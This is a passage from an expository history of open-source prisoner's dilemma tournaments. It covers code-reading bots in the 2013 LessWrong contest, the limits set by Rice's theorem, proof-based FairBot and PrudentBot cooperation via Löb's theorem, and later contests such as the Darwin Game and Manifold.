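The analyser goes through the first branch and records that `result` is certainly C. It then goes through the second branch and overwrites that record with one saying that `result` depends entirely on the analyser, so the 1% chance is lost. If the branches were in the opposite order, the final record would be that `result` is certainly C, and the analyser would defect against a MimicBot.

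Sniffnoy also came to think that the probability was the wrong thing to measure. It shows whether an opponent's move depends on the analyser's code, but not how. For example, Sniffnoy expected the analyser to cooperate with B (Watson Ladd), which was probably a JusticeBot and would have defected in return. Sniffnoy's improved plan was to measure how much the analyser could change the opponent's chances of cooperating.

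When the entries came out, Sniffnoy checked them for features that would have caused trouble for the analyser. K, R (So8res) and L (Alexei) changed the values of variables. L also used a `for` loop, which isn't part of standard Scheme and which the analyser couldn't have handled at all. Sniffnoy considered defecting against programs with such features next time. BloodyShrimp objected that this would likely lead to too many mutual defections to win.

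Early in the contest, BloodyShrimp had experimented with a more modest analysis that marked every variable whose value depended, directly or indirectly, on `eval`. This helps to show which parts of the opponent's code might depend on running another program, though not what the opponent will do. The analysis didn't have Sniffnoy's problem with programs that change variables, because it could treat each change as one more way for a variable to become marked.

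*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* explains little about L beyond its loop and changing variables, and doesn't describe how D (skepsci), E (Devin Bayer) or M (LEmma) worked. In the repetition, E and L finished ahead of the three CooperateBots, while D and M finished behind them. Skepsci and LEmma would probably have done at least as well by cooperating with everyone.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

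In the same thread, Richard_Kennaway argued that the difficulty was fundamental, citing Rice's theorem. According to the theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property, such as always cooperating, and others lack it, no test that reads code can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property.

The reason is that such a test would solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Take any program p and write another that runs p and then cooperates:

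```
(lambda (x) (p) 'C)
```

This program always cooperates if p stops, and never returns a move if p doesn't. A perfect test for CooperateBots would therefore determine whether p stops, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every p.

Kennaway concluded that no analysis is guaranteed to reveal anything interesting about an opponent unless the opponent was written to be easy to analyse. This is true of a guarantee covering all opponents, but a test can still give the right answer for many programs and no answer for the rest. For example, a program can recognise `(lambda (y) 'C)` as a CooperateBot and treat anything it can't analyse as a possible defector. During the contest, one participant recommended starting with an analyser that defects against everything, then using the remaining time to add kinds of cooperative code that it could verify. The participant also recommended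 keeping one's own code as simple as possible, so that less capable analysers could verify it too.

skepsci gave Kennaway a more precise account of the limit. A program can provably cooperate with every CooperateBot and defect against every DefectBot. Mennen's sample entry, a JusticeBot, does so. No program can cooperate with every CooperateBot and defect against everyone else, because its moves would then amount to a perfect test for CooperateBots.

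The theorem doesn't strictly apply to programs that the organiser stops after 10 seconds, because anyone can find out what such a program does in a particular game by running it for that long. But an opponent has only the same 10 seconds to find this out and make its own move, so the time limit doesn't help the contestants much.

Kennaway suggested two ways to make a future contest depend less on skill at reading code. The organiser could hide the source code and let programs only run each other, although no program would finish if they all began by running their opponents. Alternatively, entrants could attach proofs about their programs, and the organiser's software would check these proofs before the contest. A program could then cooperate with any opponent that had a proof that it would cooperate in return.

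Kennaway doubted that a program could state this condition, because it can't recognise every program that behaves as it does, so the word "me" would have no clear meaning. skepsci answered that a program's source code serves as its name. An opponent can prove that it cooperates with one particular text, which is much easier than proving that it cooperates with every program equivalent to that text.

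## Cooperation by proof, and why no entry achieved it

skepsci's remark that a program can prove things about one particular text points to another way of cooperating. A program can search for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperate if it finds one. Two such programs don't need matching code, and neither has to run the other.

Six people worked this out in April 2013 at a workshop in Berkeley held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research nonprofit. They were Patrick LaVictoire, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and Marcello Herreshoff. LaVictoire announced their results in a LessWrong post, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Commenters on Mennen's contest were linking to the post by 6 June, a month before entries closed, so entrants had plenty of time to use the theory,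 but none is known to have done so.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. According to LaVictoire, the forum member cousin_it introduced it on LessWrong in 2010. The group's paper, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines it using Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can also express statements about programs and proofs, because both can be encoded as numbers. The rule is

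FB(X) = C if and only if PA ⊢ [X(FB) = C],

where X(FB) is the move X makes when it receives FairBot's code, and ⊢ means "proves".

If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

The outcome is harder to work out when two FairBots play each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Mutual cooperation would be consistent with this rule, but mutual defection seems to be consistent with it too.

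A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question. Write □φ for the statement "PA proves φ". Löb's theorem is

if PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

In words, if PA can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then PA can prove the statement itself. So PA can't prove □φ → φ for any φ it can't already prove, which is surprising because □φ → φ seems to mean only that PA's proofs are reliable. For example, if PA could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it could also prove 0 = 1. A consistent PA therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

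Now take two FairBots with different code, FB₁ and FB₂. Let A be the statement that FB₁ cooperates with FB₂, and B the statement that FB₂ cooperates with FB₁. PA can prove each of these lines:

1. □B → A and □A → B. (Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does.)
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). (This combines the two halves of line 1.)
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). (A proof of both statements contains a proof of each.)
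4. □(A and B) → (A and B). (This follows from lines 2 and 3.)
5. A and B. (This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.)

Since PA proves A and B, each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate. This is called Löbian cooperation.

The argument doesn't work for mutual defection because a FairBot defects only when there is no proof, and PA can't prove that a proof is missing without assuming its own consistency. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also studies CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Because defection is the move that needs a proof here, the argument that makes two FairBots cooperate makes two CupodBots defect. When CupodBot meets FairBot, CupodBot cooperates and FairBot defects.

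CliqueBots cooperate only with programs whose text is identical to their own, but FairBots can cooperate with each other even if they are in different programming languages and use different axioms. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot using PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent still cooperates with one using PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

A real program can't search forever, but it can check every proof up to some fixed length and defect if none shows that its opponent will cooperate. Two of these limited FairBots also cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough. They don't need an endless chain of proofs about each other's proofs, because a version of Löb's theorem applies to proofs of limited length.

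### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, although it could safely defect and get 3 points instead of 2. LaVictoire considers this a serious flaw, because anything in nature that doesn't predict an agent's actions can count as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, and an agent shouldn't make concessions to a rock for not falling on it.

PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. Otherwise it defects.

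PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs it to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and proving that no such proof exists takes PA+1 rather than PA alone. With PA+1, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots, defects against CooperateBot, and remains unexploitable.

PrudentBot's test against DefectBot is not arbitrary, because Barasz and colleagues prove that PrudentBot needs to consider some third party. Suppose a program bases its move only on what PA can prove about the opponent's move against it. If it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return. CooperateBot also provably cooperates, so the program can't distinguish the two and must cooperate with CooperateBot as well.

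FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, programs whose moves depend only on what can be proved about the opponent's moves against them and against simpler modal agents. A shortcut makes it possible to work out how two modal agents play each other without searching for proofs. Barasz and Herreshoff wrote a program that used it, and LaVictoire says the group found nothing better than an earlier, clumsier design until they had this program.

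### A theorem prover in ten seconds

Someone in Mennen's announcement thread asked whether a program that searched for proofs was feasible or would run out of time. The reply was that such a program would have to contain a theorem prover, which is a large piece of software, and that this prover would have to prove theorems about itself and about the opponent's prover. Löbian cooperation was therefore "not your best bet in this tournament".

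The reply was right. Checking every possible proof is infeasible even for short proofs, since an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10¹³⁰ strings of 100 symbols. Even a good prover that searched more selectively would need an exact mathematical description of Racket. Mennen also allowed random numbers, threads and clock readings, all of which make it harder to prove what a program will return.

The theorists hadn't claimed that their programs were practical. LaVictoire called the result "a far cry from a practical approach". In the later workshop version of the paper, LaVictoire and colleagues assume that programs can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that immediately determines whether a statement is provable.

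The search is still impractical. Duclaux and colleagues study FairBots with a limit on proof length, but they prove theorems about the programs instead of running them. The work takes up about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and AI models wrote most of those lines. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), an earlier workshop paper by five of the six authors, covers all 45 pairings of nine programs, including each program against itself. In that paper, an automated system found its own proofs for 40 of the 45 results. Software can now find many of these proofs, but writing a contest entry that finds them by itself in 10 seconds is much harder.

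PrudentBot raises a further difficulty. Duclaux and colleagues point out that when proofs have a length limit, a program can only search for longer proofs, since moving to a stronger system doesn't avoid the consistency problem. It is an open question how long a proof has to be to show that a system has no short contradictions, and the outcomes of some pairings depend on the answer.

### Entry P

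Entry P (nshepperd) was the closest thing in the contest to a proof-based program, although it ran its opponents and didn't prove anything about them. In *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*, nshepperd described it as a sort of variation on PrudentBot, designed to get cooperation from the MimicBots that So8res had proposed. The original plan was to cooperate if both of these conditions held, and otherwise to defect:

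- the opponent cooperates with P if P cooperates;
- the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The second condition would have let P exploit CooperateBots. nshepperd dropped it so that the JusticeBots would still cooperate with P, which left P with a single condition, like FairBot.

The remaining condition differs from FairBot's. FairBot and PrudentBot need a proof that the opponent will cooperate, while P only checked what the opponent would do if P cooperated. P could therefore run the check before choosing its own move. nshepperd later explained how this kind of reasoning works on solipsist's MimicBot, which runs its opponent and usually copies the result. A program facing MimicBot replaces that result with C, then with D, and compares MimicBot's chance of cooperating in each case. The difference is huge, so the program should cooperate.

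A detail of how Racket handles eval stopped P. To run a piece of code, eval needs a namespace, a table that defines names such as `+` and `if`. If code in a Racket file doesn't supply one, almost nothing is defined, and during the contest one reader found that even `(eval '(+ 1 1))` produced an error. In an interactive session, eval defaults to the session's own definitions. Mennen told entrants to assume that eval would work properly.

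nshepperd hadn't realised that P's own version of eval needed to work when a program left out the namespace. P therefore crashed on `(eval x)`, which is how Mennen's sample entry and most other simulators ran their opponents. P could simulate a CooperateBot, but it failed against the kind of program it was designed for.

P scored 25 in the official run and averaged 26.55 in the repetition, close to the 26.1 of the CooperateBots. This similarity is expected, because a crash earns a program the same points as cooperating. nshepperd doubted that P would have won even if it had run correctly, and suggested that organisers of future contests publish beforehand the exact code used to run the matches. Mennen apologised and said his tests hadn't been sophisticated enough to reveal the problem.

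### PrudentBot against the MimicBots

After the contest, nshepperd also used PrudentBot to criticise So8res's plan. A Rank N MimicBot copies the opponent's move against Rank N − 1, and PrudentBot shows how much difference this can make.

Write PB for PrudentBot and Mₙ for the Rank n MimicBot, with M₀ as CooperateBot.

1. PB(M₀) = D, because M₀ cooperates with DefectBot and so fails PrudentBot's second condition.
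2. M₁(PB) = PB(M₀) = D, because Rank 1 copies what PrudentBot does to Rank 0.
3. PB(M₁) = D, because Rank 1 defects against PrudentBot, so there is no proof that it cooperates.
4. M₂(PB) = PB(M₁) = D, and therefore PB(M₂) = D.

The last step repeats for every higher rank. PrudentBot and a Rank 1000 MimicBot would each cooperate with a partner that cooperated in return, but they defect against each other because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, which isn't in the game.

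FairBot starts the chain differently because it can prove that M₀ cooperates, so FB(M₀) = C. Rank 1 copies that move and cooperates with FairBot. PA can prove this too, so FB(M₁) = C, and the same reasoning gives mutual cooperation at every rank.

| Opponent | PrudentBot's points | FairBot's points |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 0 (CooperateBot) | 3 | 2 |
| Rank 1 (JusticeBot) | 1 | 2 |
| Any higher rank | 1 | 2 |

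PrudentBot scores one point more than FairBot against each CooperateBot and one point less against each JusticeBot or higher MimicBot. nshepperd had faced the same trade-off when deciding whether to keep P's second condition.

solipsist's MimicBot runs the opponent on its own code, but that doesn't help it with PrudentBot. It occasionally cooperates without simulating anyone, even against DefectBot, so PrudentBot can't prove that it defects there. FairBot should cooperate with it, by an argument like the one for two FairBots. If PA proves that this MimicBot cooperates with FairBot whatever random numbers it draws, then FairBot cooperates. But if FairBot cooperates, the MimicBot does cooperate whatever it draws, since it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that it cooperates.

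### How FairBot might have scored

No FairBot played in Mennen's contest. The following reasoning is about an ideal FairBot with unlimited time to search for proofs, and it assumes that any opponent trying to simulate FairBot could finish.

| Opponent | Opponent's move | FairBot's move | FairBot's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| H (CooperateBot), I (Sean Nolan), J (oaz) | C | C | 2 |
| A JusticeBot, or a MimicBot of any higher rank | C | C | 2 |
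| A (rpglover64), C (THE BLACK KNIGHT) | C half of the time | D | 2 on average |
| Q (Margaret Sy) | C a fifth of the time | D | 1.4 on average |
| S (Quinn), O (caa), T (HonoreDB) | D | D | 1 |
| D (skepsci), if it is the program described below | C | D | 3 |

FairBot defects against the coin-flippers because it can't prove that they cooperate. The statement "A returns C" is false for half of the random numbers A might draw, so a reliable proof system won't prove it. Defecting is the right move, since the coin-flippers ignore their input and can't punish it. FairBot also avoids an error that a program can make if it runs its opponent once, which is to cooperate because a coin-flipper returned C in that run, even though it may return D in the actual game.

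T first checks whether FairBot cooperates with a disguised DefectBot. It doesn't, so T copies FairBot's move against T. But to prove that T cooperates, FairBot would have to prove that its own search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails, and PA can't prove that. So FairBot defects, and T does too. O finds that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, then copies FairBot's move against DefectBot and defects.

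The last row of the table is less certain. Duclaux and colleagues took some of their programs from Mennen's contest, and one of them, DBot, cooperates with DefectBot and defects against itself. An entrant reported noticing that his own program did this and submitting it anyway, so DBot is probably skepsci's D. DBot's moves against the paper's other programs are consistent with cooperating if and only if the opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot, so D would cooperate with it. But FairBot couldn't prove this, for the same reason as with T, so it would defect and exploit D by accident.

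Some results would depend on the details of FairBot's code. U (SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot) would cooperate if that code contained the word "quine", and K (selbram) might cooperate if FairBot passed K's check for proper quining.

FairBot gets 1 point from an opponent that defects, 2 from one that provably cooperates, and 3 from one that cooperates without FairBot being able to prove it. Over 20 games,

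FairBot's score = 20 + (opponents who cooperate) + (those whose cooperation it can't prove).

About 13 opponents cooperated with a CooperateBot in the repetition. S and O would treat FairBot worse than a CooperateBot, and D would treat it better, so 12 is a reasonable guess for FairBot. Of those 12, FairBot would be unable to prove the cooperation of D and, on average, 1.2 of the three random programs. This gives 20 + 12 + 2.2, or about 34 points, though the guess could easily be wrong by two or three points. That score would have put FairBot roughly level with N (BloodyShrimp) and Q and behind K and S. PrudentBot would probably have done about as well or slightly worse, because it would have gained points by defecting against the CooperateBots but lost the cooperation of the JusticeBots by doing so.

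Even with unlimited computing power, FairBot might not have won the contest, which rewarded the highest total score. The theory guarantees that nobody exploits FairBot and that certain opponents cooperate with it. DefectBot can't be exploited either, so the first guarantee means little without the second, and the benefit of the second depends on who enters. S got 3 points from each JusticeBot by cooperating with CooperateBots and defecting against the JusticeBot itself. FairBot gets only 2 from a JusticeBot because it cooperates whenever it can prove that its opponent does.

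Barasz and colleagues knew they hadn't found a best program. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X, so no program does best against every opponent. This remains a problem among modal agents. Barasz and colleagues gave the example of TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. They argued that nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, but some entries in Mennen's tournament used rules that were almost as odd, such as U's search for the word "quine".

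Their guarantees also weaken outside the class of modal agents. JustBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit it, because modal agents respond only to behaviour and JustBot treats them exactly as FairBot would. An ordinary program can exploit it by cooperating only with FairBot's exact source code. During the contest, one commenter confused JustBot with wubbles's JusticeBot and concluded that JusticeBot was safe from modal agents. After Yudkowsky corrected him, he found a modal agent that exploits JusticeBot.

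FairBot looks stronger when the mix of programs can change over time. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which those that scored above average became more common. The eight included CooperateBot, DefectBot and a FairBot with a length limit. In the main version, every randomly started population ended in full cooperation. In some, only FairBot survived, but in most it coexisted with CooperateBot and a program that behaves like a JusticeBot. These populations had no coin-flippers, and mutual defection earned 0 points instead of 1, so the result doesn't directly apply to Mennen's tournament. But it suggests that some of FairBot's disadvantage there came from playing only one round against opponents that a longer contest would have eliminated.

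### Programs that nobody can analyse

FairBot treats an opponent it can't analyse as a defector. A commenter on LaVictoire's post suggested that it might be better to cooperate with very long programs when the proof search fails. Another replied that this would be easy to exploit, because a program could hide a simple decision to defect in long, confusing code.

A third participant worried that FairBot's policy amounts to defecting against anyone sufficiently smarter than you. The reply was that an intelligent program can still make its response to you easy to prove, even if it uses complicated reasoning on others, so FairBot would defect only against opponents that don't let it work out how they will treat FairBot. That answer works for authors who want FairBots to cooperate with their programs, but most of Mennen's entrants had no reason to expect to face a FairBot.

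### Proposals for a contest of proofs

Entrants could make proof practical by finding the proofs themselves and leaving their programs only to check them, which is far easier. During Mennen's contest, a commenter proposed calling a program Reasonable if it provably cooperates with every program that it can prove is Reasonable. Each program could carry a proof that it is Reasonable for opponents to check.

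Another participant pointed out that a group containing only a single CliqueBot also fits the definition. The first commenter tried to fix this by choosing the largest possible Reasonable group, but there can be several incompatible groups that can't be enlarged, so authors would still have to agree on which one to join.

Richard_Kennaway ran into the same difficulty with his proposal for a contest in which the organiser's software checks entrants' proofs. He thought entrants would need to agree beforehand on the exact wording of the statements they wanted to prove about themselves.

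Kennaway then suggested replacing the programs with lists of axioms about whom each entry cooperates with, perhaps written in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The organiser would combine the two players' lists and have the computer deduce both moves. skepsci asked what would happen if the lists contradicted each other, since the computer might then prove both that an entry cooperates and that it defects. Kennaway replied that everyone would know the order in which the computer searches, and that the first answer it found would count. But this would reward entrants for getting their preferred answer found first, and the organiser would at least have to stop them from submitting the axiom "my opponent cooperates".

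A contest restricted to modal agents would avoid most of these problems. A match between any two modal agents has a definite result, and Barasz and Herreshoff's program could already calculate it for reasonably simple ones. In Mennen's announcement thread, the commenter who had warned against Löbian cooperation suggested that LaVictoire could hold such a tournament, and someone seconded the idea. People at the MIRI workshop had already nicknamed these matches "modal combat", and a reader of LaVictoire's post wanted to see a game with that name.

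There is no sign that anyone held this contest. A later forum post by transhumanist atom understander mentions "MIRI's tournament", in which programs read a logical description of their opponent's behaviour, but this seems to be a loose name for the theoretical setting. Barasz and Herreshoff's program calculated matches between agents that the researchers had designed, so the results don't show what outside entrants would have submitted.

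## Later contests between programs that could read or run each other

Participants in the 2013 contest had many ideas for a second one. In *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, several wanted each pair of programs to play many times, to reduce the effect of luck. The hundred-run repetition of the 2013 contest suggests that this would have changed the winner but not made the programs more cooperative.

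Others wanted programs to be easier to write and analyse. One participant proposed banning clocks, threads and nearly all libraries, and disqualifying anyone who exploited quirks of the language instead of playing the dilemma. He suggested a restricted version of Python because more people could use it. Someone who replied accepted most of his proposals but asked him to keep Lisp, perhaps with only one way to set variables and one kind of loop.

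Someone also asked about a language in which every program always stops. That would prevent endless loops, but programs could not simulate arbitrary opponents. If such a language had eval, an entrant could write a program that runs its opponent on the opponent's own code and returns the opposite move. Given its own code, this program would have to return the opposite of what it returns, which is impossible.

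Sniffnoy suggested adding a CooperateBot, a DefectBot and a random program as default entries. Another idea was to keep all 21 old programs in the contest so that new entrants could study them first. There was also renewed interest in passing each program its own source code.

To keep the rules simple, Mennen had turned down most of the suggestions made before the first contest. He thought the new suggestions ranged "from probably not helpful to difficult to implement", and he had made no progress toward better rules himself.

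Other people then organised contests that tried several of these changes.

| Contest | Turns per match | Access to the opponent | Programs | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mennen, 2013 | 1 | Read and run | 21 | Q (Margaret Sy), which chose at random |
| LessWrong, 2014 | 100 | Run only | 11 | CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot, tied |
| Darwin Game, 2020 | At least 100 | Read and run | 54, including the organiser's own | EarlyBirdMimicBot |
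| Manifold | 1 to 100 | Read and run | 42 | Multicore's simulator |

### 2014: running the opponent without reading it

The 2014 contest used the iterated game, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator, who got 0. Entrants wrote their programs in Haskell, or described them in words for the organiser to translate. A program couldn't read its opponent's code, but it could run the opponent from any history of moves.

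Richard_Kennaway had proposed something similar after the 2013 contest. Repeated play can prevent the endless chain of simulations that such a contest could produce. A program can simulate its opponent's move on a later turn, and the simulated opponent can do the same for a turn later still, but the chain has to stop at turn 100.

One participant used this to design a program that cooperates until either player defects, then defects for the rest of the match. On turn 98 it also simulates the last two turns, and defects if the simulation shows the opponent defecting on either. An opponent that defects on turn 98 gains 2 points on that turn but loses at least 4 over the last two. One that would first defect on turn 99 or 100 faces defection on all of the last three turns, and gets at most 3 points from them instead of 9. The opponent therefore does best by cooperating for the whole match, which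 earns it 300 points.

All the programs in the contest played each other, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and the rest started again, until one program won or the remaining programs tied. The organiser ran this procedure 1,000 times. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied for first place in 968 runs, and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot tied with them in 963 of those. All three used simulation to find out whether an opponent would punish defection, and generally cooperated if it would.

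Random play did badly. AnderBot, which had a 10% chance of defecting each turn after an opening period, never survived the first stage. Opponents could respond to its defections on the next turn, which was impossible in Mennen's one-turn game, and 1,000 runs made a lucky win unlikely. The contest changed both conditions at once, so its results can't show how much each mattered.

The contest's results also don't show that simulation was the key to winning. SimHatingTitForTat, a variant of Tit for Tat that didn't simulate other programs, had the second-highest average score in the first stage, and DavidMonRoBot's author thought plain Tit for Tat would have done about as well as his program.

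Looking ahead could even lower a program's score. DavidMonRoBot would have cooperated with SimpleTFTseerBot until the last turn, when defecting would have gained it points. SimpleTFTseerBot simulated that turn at the start of the match, detected the defection, and defected immediately. The two then defected against each other for the rest of the match, which lowered DavidMonRoBot's score by about 200 points.

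### 2020: an alliance of clones

Forum member lsusr ran the next contest, based on an earlier one by Zvi, who had criticised the 2013 entrants for misjudging their opponents. According to lsusr's *The Darwin Game* (2020), each player chose a whole number from 0 to 5 on every turn. If the numbers totalled 5 or less, each player scored its own number in points. Otherwise both got nothing. Two programs could cooperate by alternately playing 2 and 3, one playing 2 while the other played 3, which gave each an average of 2.5 points per turn.

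Each program started with 100 copies. After every round, its share of all the points became its share of the copies in the next round, so successful programs gradually replaced the others. Programs could read and run their opponents' code, and lsusr offered to write entries for people who couldn't program.

These rules allowed the kind of clique that Mennen's ban on copying had prevented. Vanilla_cabs recruited nine others to submit a program called CloneBot. Their entries shared the same code except for one section that each entrant could write, which was supposed to run only from round 90. Until then, the clones would cooperate perfectly with one another and become steadily more aggressive towards everyone else. They used the lengths of their private sections to decide which of them would play 3 first.

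Eight members submitted a clone and one submitted nothing. The tenth, Multicore, spent more than eight hours looking for a way to pass the clones' check while running different code, and found one that used the group separator character. The clones' checker treated this character as a line break, but Python didn't. Multicore replaced the line breaks after a comment with group separators, so the checker still found all of CloneBot's lines, but Python treated them as part of the comment and skipped them.

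The 2013 Scheme template would not have had this weakness, because it compared lists, which contain no comments or line breaks. But CloneBot's designers had also intended to check everything outside the private section. Such a check is reliable only if it interprets the program's text the same way the language does.

Before round 90, Multicore's program, EarlyBirdMimicBot, cooperated with the clones and also with outsiders that the clones were fighting. Suppose a fifth of the pool consists of outsiders that always play 3 against a clone. A clone that also keeps playing 3 gets nothing from them and averages 2 points a turn overall, while a program that cooperates with every other program averages 2.5. The clone's numbers then shrink by a fifth relative to that program in every round. If the proportions stayed the same, the clone would lose about nine tenths of its relative share in ten rounds.

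In the official run, EarlyBirdMimicBot took the lead between rounds 21 and 40 and eventually eliminated every other program. A clique member who had put the chance of a clone winning at 75% wrote in the comments on the conclusion of *The Darwin Game* that he was disappointed the clones didn't reach round 90. *The Darwin Game* records that all eight clones died out between rounds 42 and 60 in an unofficial run that left out one program by mistake. The clique won another unofficial run, in which the game engine had several bugs.

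Simulation contributed almost nothing to EarlyBirdMimicBot's victory. For safety, the bot ran only programs with at most two opening brackets in their code. Only two qualified, both helpers that other people had entered at Multicore's request. Multicore later concluded that the bot hadn't needed simulation.

In 2013, nshepperd had noticed that an entry could tamper with any program that simulated it. In a later contest, MeasureBot did this by searching the running software for an object that chose moves and replacing its method with one that always returned 0. Another entrant, Taleuntum, falsely claimed to have submitted a program that crashed simulators. One member of the clique said he might have entered a simulator if he hadn't believed the claim.

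Randomness was also useful, for breaking deadlocks rather than misleading opponents. Two identical strategies that both keep playing 3 get nothing until one plays a lower number. Insub's CooperateBot, which finished second, flipped a coin in such cases, and once the two numbers added up to 5, it kept alternating.

### Manifold: 240 characters of JavaScript

Isaac King held a contest, *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Programs received their own source code, their opponent's source code, the history of the match and a function for running other programs. The payoffs were the same as Mennen's. Each pair played a random number of games between 1 and 100, and King averaged the points over each match. Programs also played against themselves.

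Entrants still made programming errors, even with a better-known language and built-in tools. King received 62 programs and excluded eight before the start, mostly for interfering with variables outside their own code. Twelve more failed during the contest, eight because of syntax errors, leaving 42 programs.

The payoffs match, so we can compare points per game with the 2013 field. The 2013 figures below come from the hundred-run repetition, and K (selbram) stands in for a DefectBot.

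| Program | 2013 | Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.31 | 1.01 |
| Fair coin | 1.61 | 1.09 |
| Always defects | 1.81 | 1.36 |
| Average of the field | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| Best program | 1.85 | 2.03 |

The coin fell from above average to 39th out of 42, partly because opponents could now punish it. Some programs were grim triggers, which cooperate until the opponent defects once and then defect for the rest of the match. In a long match against a grim trigger, a coin gets about half a point per game, DefectBot gets about 1, and Tit for Tat gets 2. DefectBot fell to 26th place, while Tit for Tat came tenth.

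But repetition didn't make the field as a whole more cooperative. The average scores imply that about 42% of moves on Manifold were cooperative, compared with 47% in 2013. Unconditional cooperation also still scored worse than unconditional defection. The scores imply that opponents cooperated with a CooperateBot about 50% of the time and with a DefectBot about 18% of the time. That difference of 32 percentage points is larger than the roughly 24 in 2013, but well below the 50 at which the two bots would score equally.

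Multicore won again with a program that did well by identifying opponents worth cooperating with. The program simulated its opponent's current move, then the opponent's next two moves if the program defected twice in a row. If the opponent cooperated at first and then defected both times, the program played Tit for Tat. Otherwise it defected. This let it exploit CooperateBots, avoid exploitation by DefectBots, and cooperate with Tit for Tat and grim triggers.

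This is close to what Sniffnoy had wanted to measure in 2013, which was how much a program could change its opponent's chances of cooperating. The test is much easier in a repeated game than in Mennen's one-turn game, because a program can invent a history in which it defected and see how the opponent responds.

Multicore also avoided using King's function for running opponents, because an opponent could recognise it and behave differently in a simulation. The program instead built its own copy of the opponent the same way the tournament software did, within 240 characters.

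Knowing the opponents in advance helped almost as much as simulation. King allowed each person three entries, two of which had to be public, and told every program its opponent's identification number, so entrants could store a suitable response to each known opponent. Programs that did this took the next three places after Multicore's when the contest was repeated 100 times. Entrants on Manifold had to guess much less about their opponents than those in 2013.

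Betting also gave entrants a new reason to help a rival. An entrant called roma submitted three programs that favoured Multicore's, explaining that it was easier to make money by betting on a strong program and improving its chances than by writing the winner. Multicore said they had not arranged this, and that the top five would have finished in the same order without such helpers.

A rough estimate narrowly supports this for first place. A helper that cooperates when it would otherwise have defected is worth 2 points per match. Multicore had four helpers, including a program that favoured certain identification numbers, and the runner-up, Benjamin Cosman, had two. Subtracting these points from the official scores would leave Multicore on about 77.5, less than a point ahead of Daniel Filan, who finished third and had no helpers.

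### Tit for Tat in a different field

The most systematic evidence that which strategy wins depends on its opponents comes from Axelrod's second tournament. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* describes how researchers restored and reran the original Fortran programs. One strategy did unexpectedly badly, but Tit for Tat won, as it had in the 1980s.

The researchers then added between one and four new strategies to the original programs, and Tit for Tat still won a large proportion of the tournaments. When they entered every strategy in a modern library of more than 250, the best program from Axelrod's tournament came only 16th. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program according to its scores, had produced almost all of the top fifteen.

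Vincent Knight, one of the researchers, concludes that Axelrod's field particularly suited Tit for Tat and that it is a mistake to generalise from it. Running the same programs again tests whether the winner was lucky, and Tit for Tat passed that test. Testing whether its strategy is good more generally requires different opponents. The hundred-run repetition of Mennen's contest tested for luck, but nobody has entered the same 21 programs in a larger one-turn field to see how they do against other opponents.
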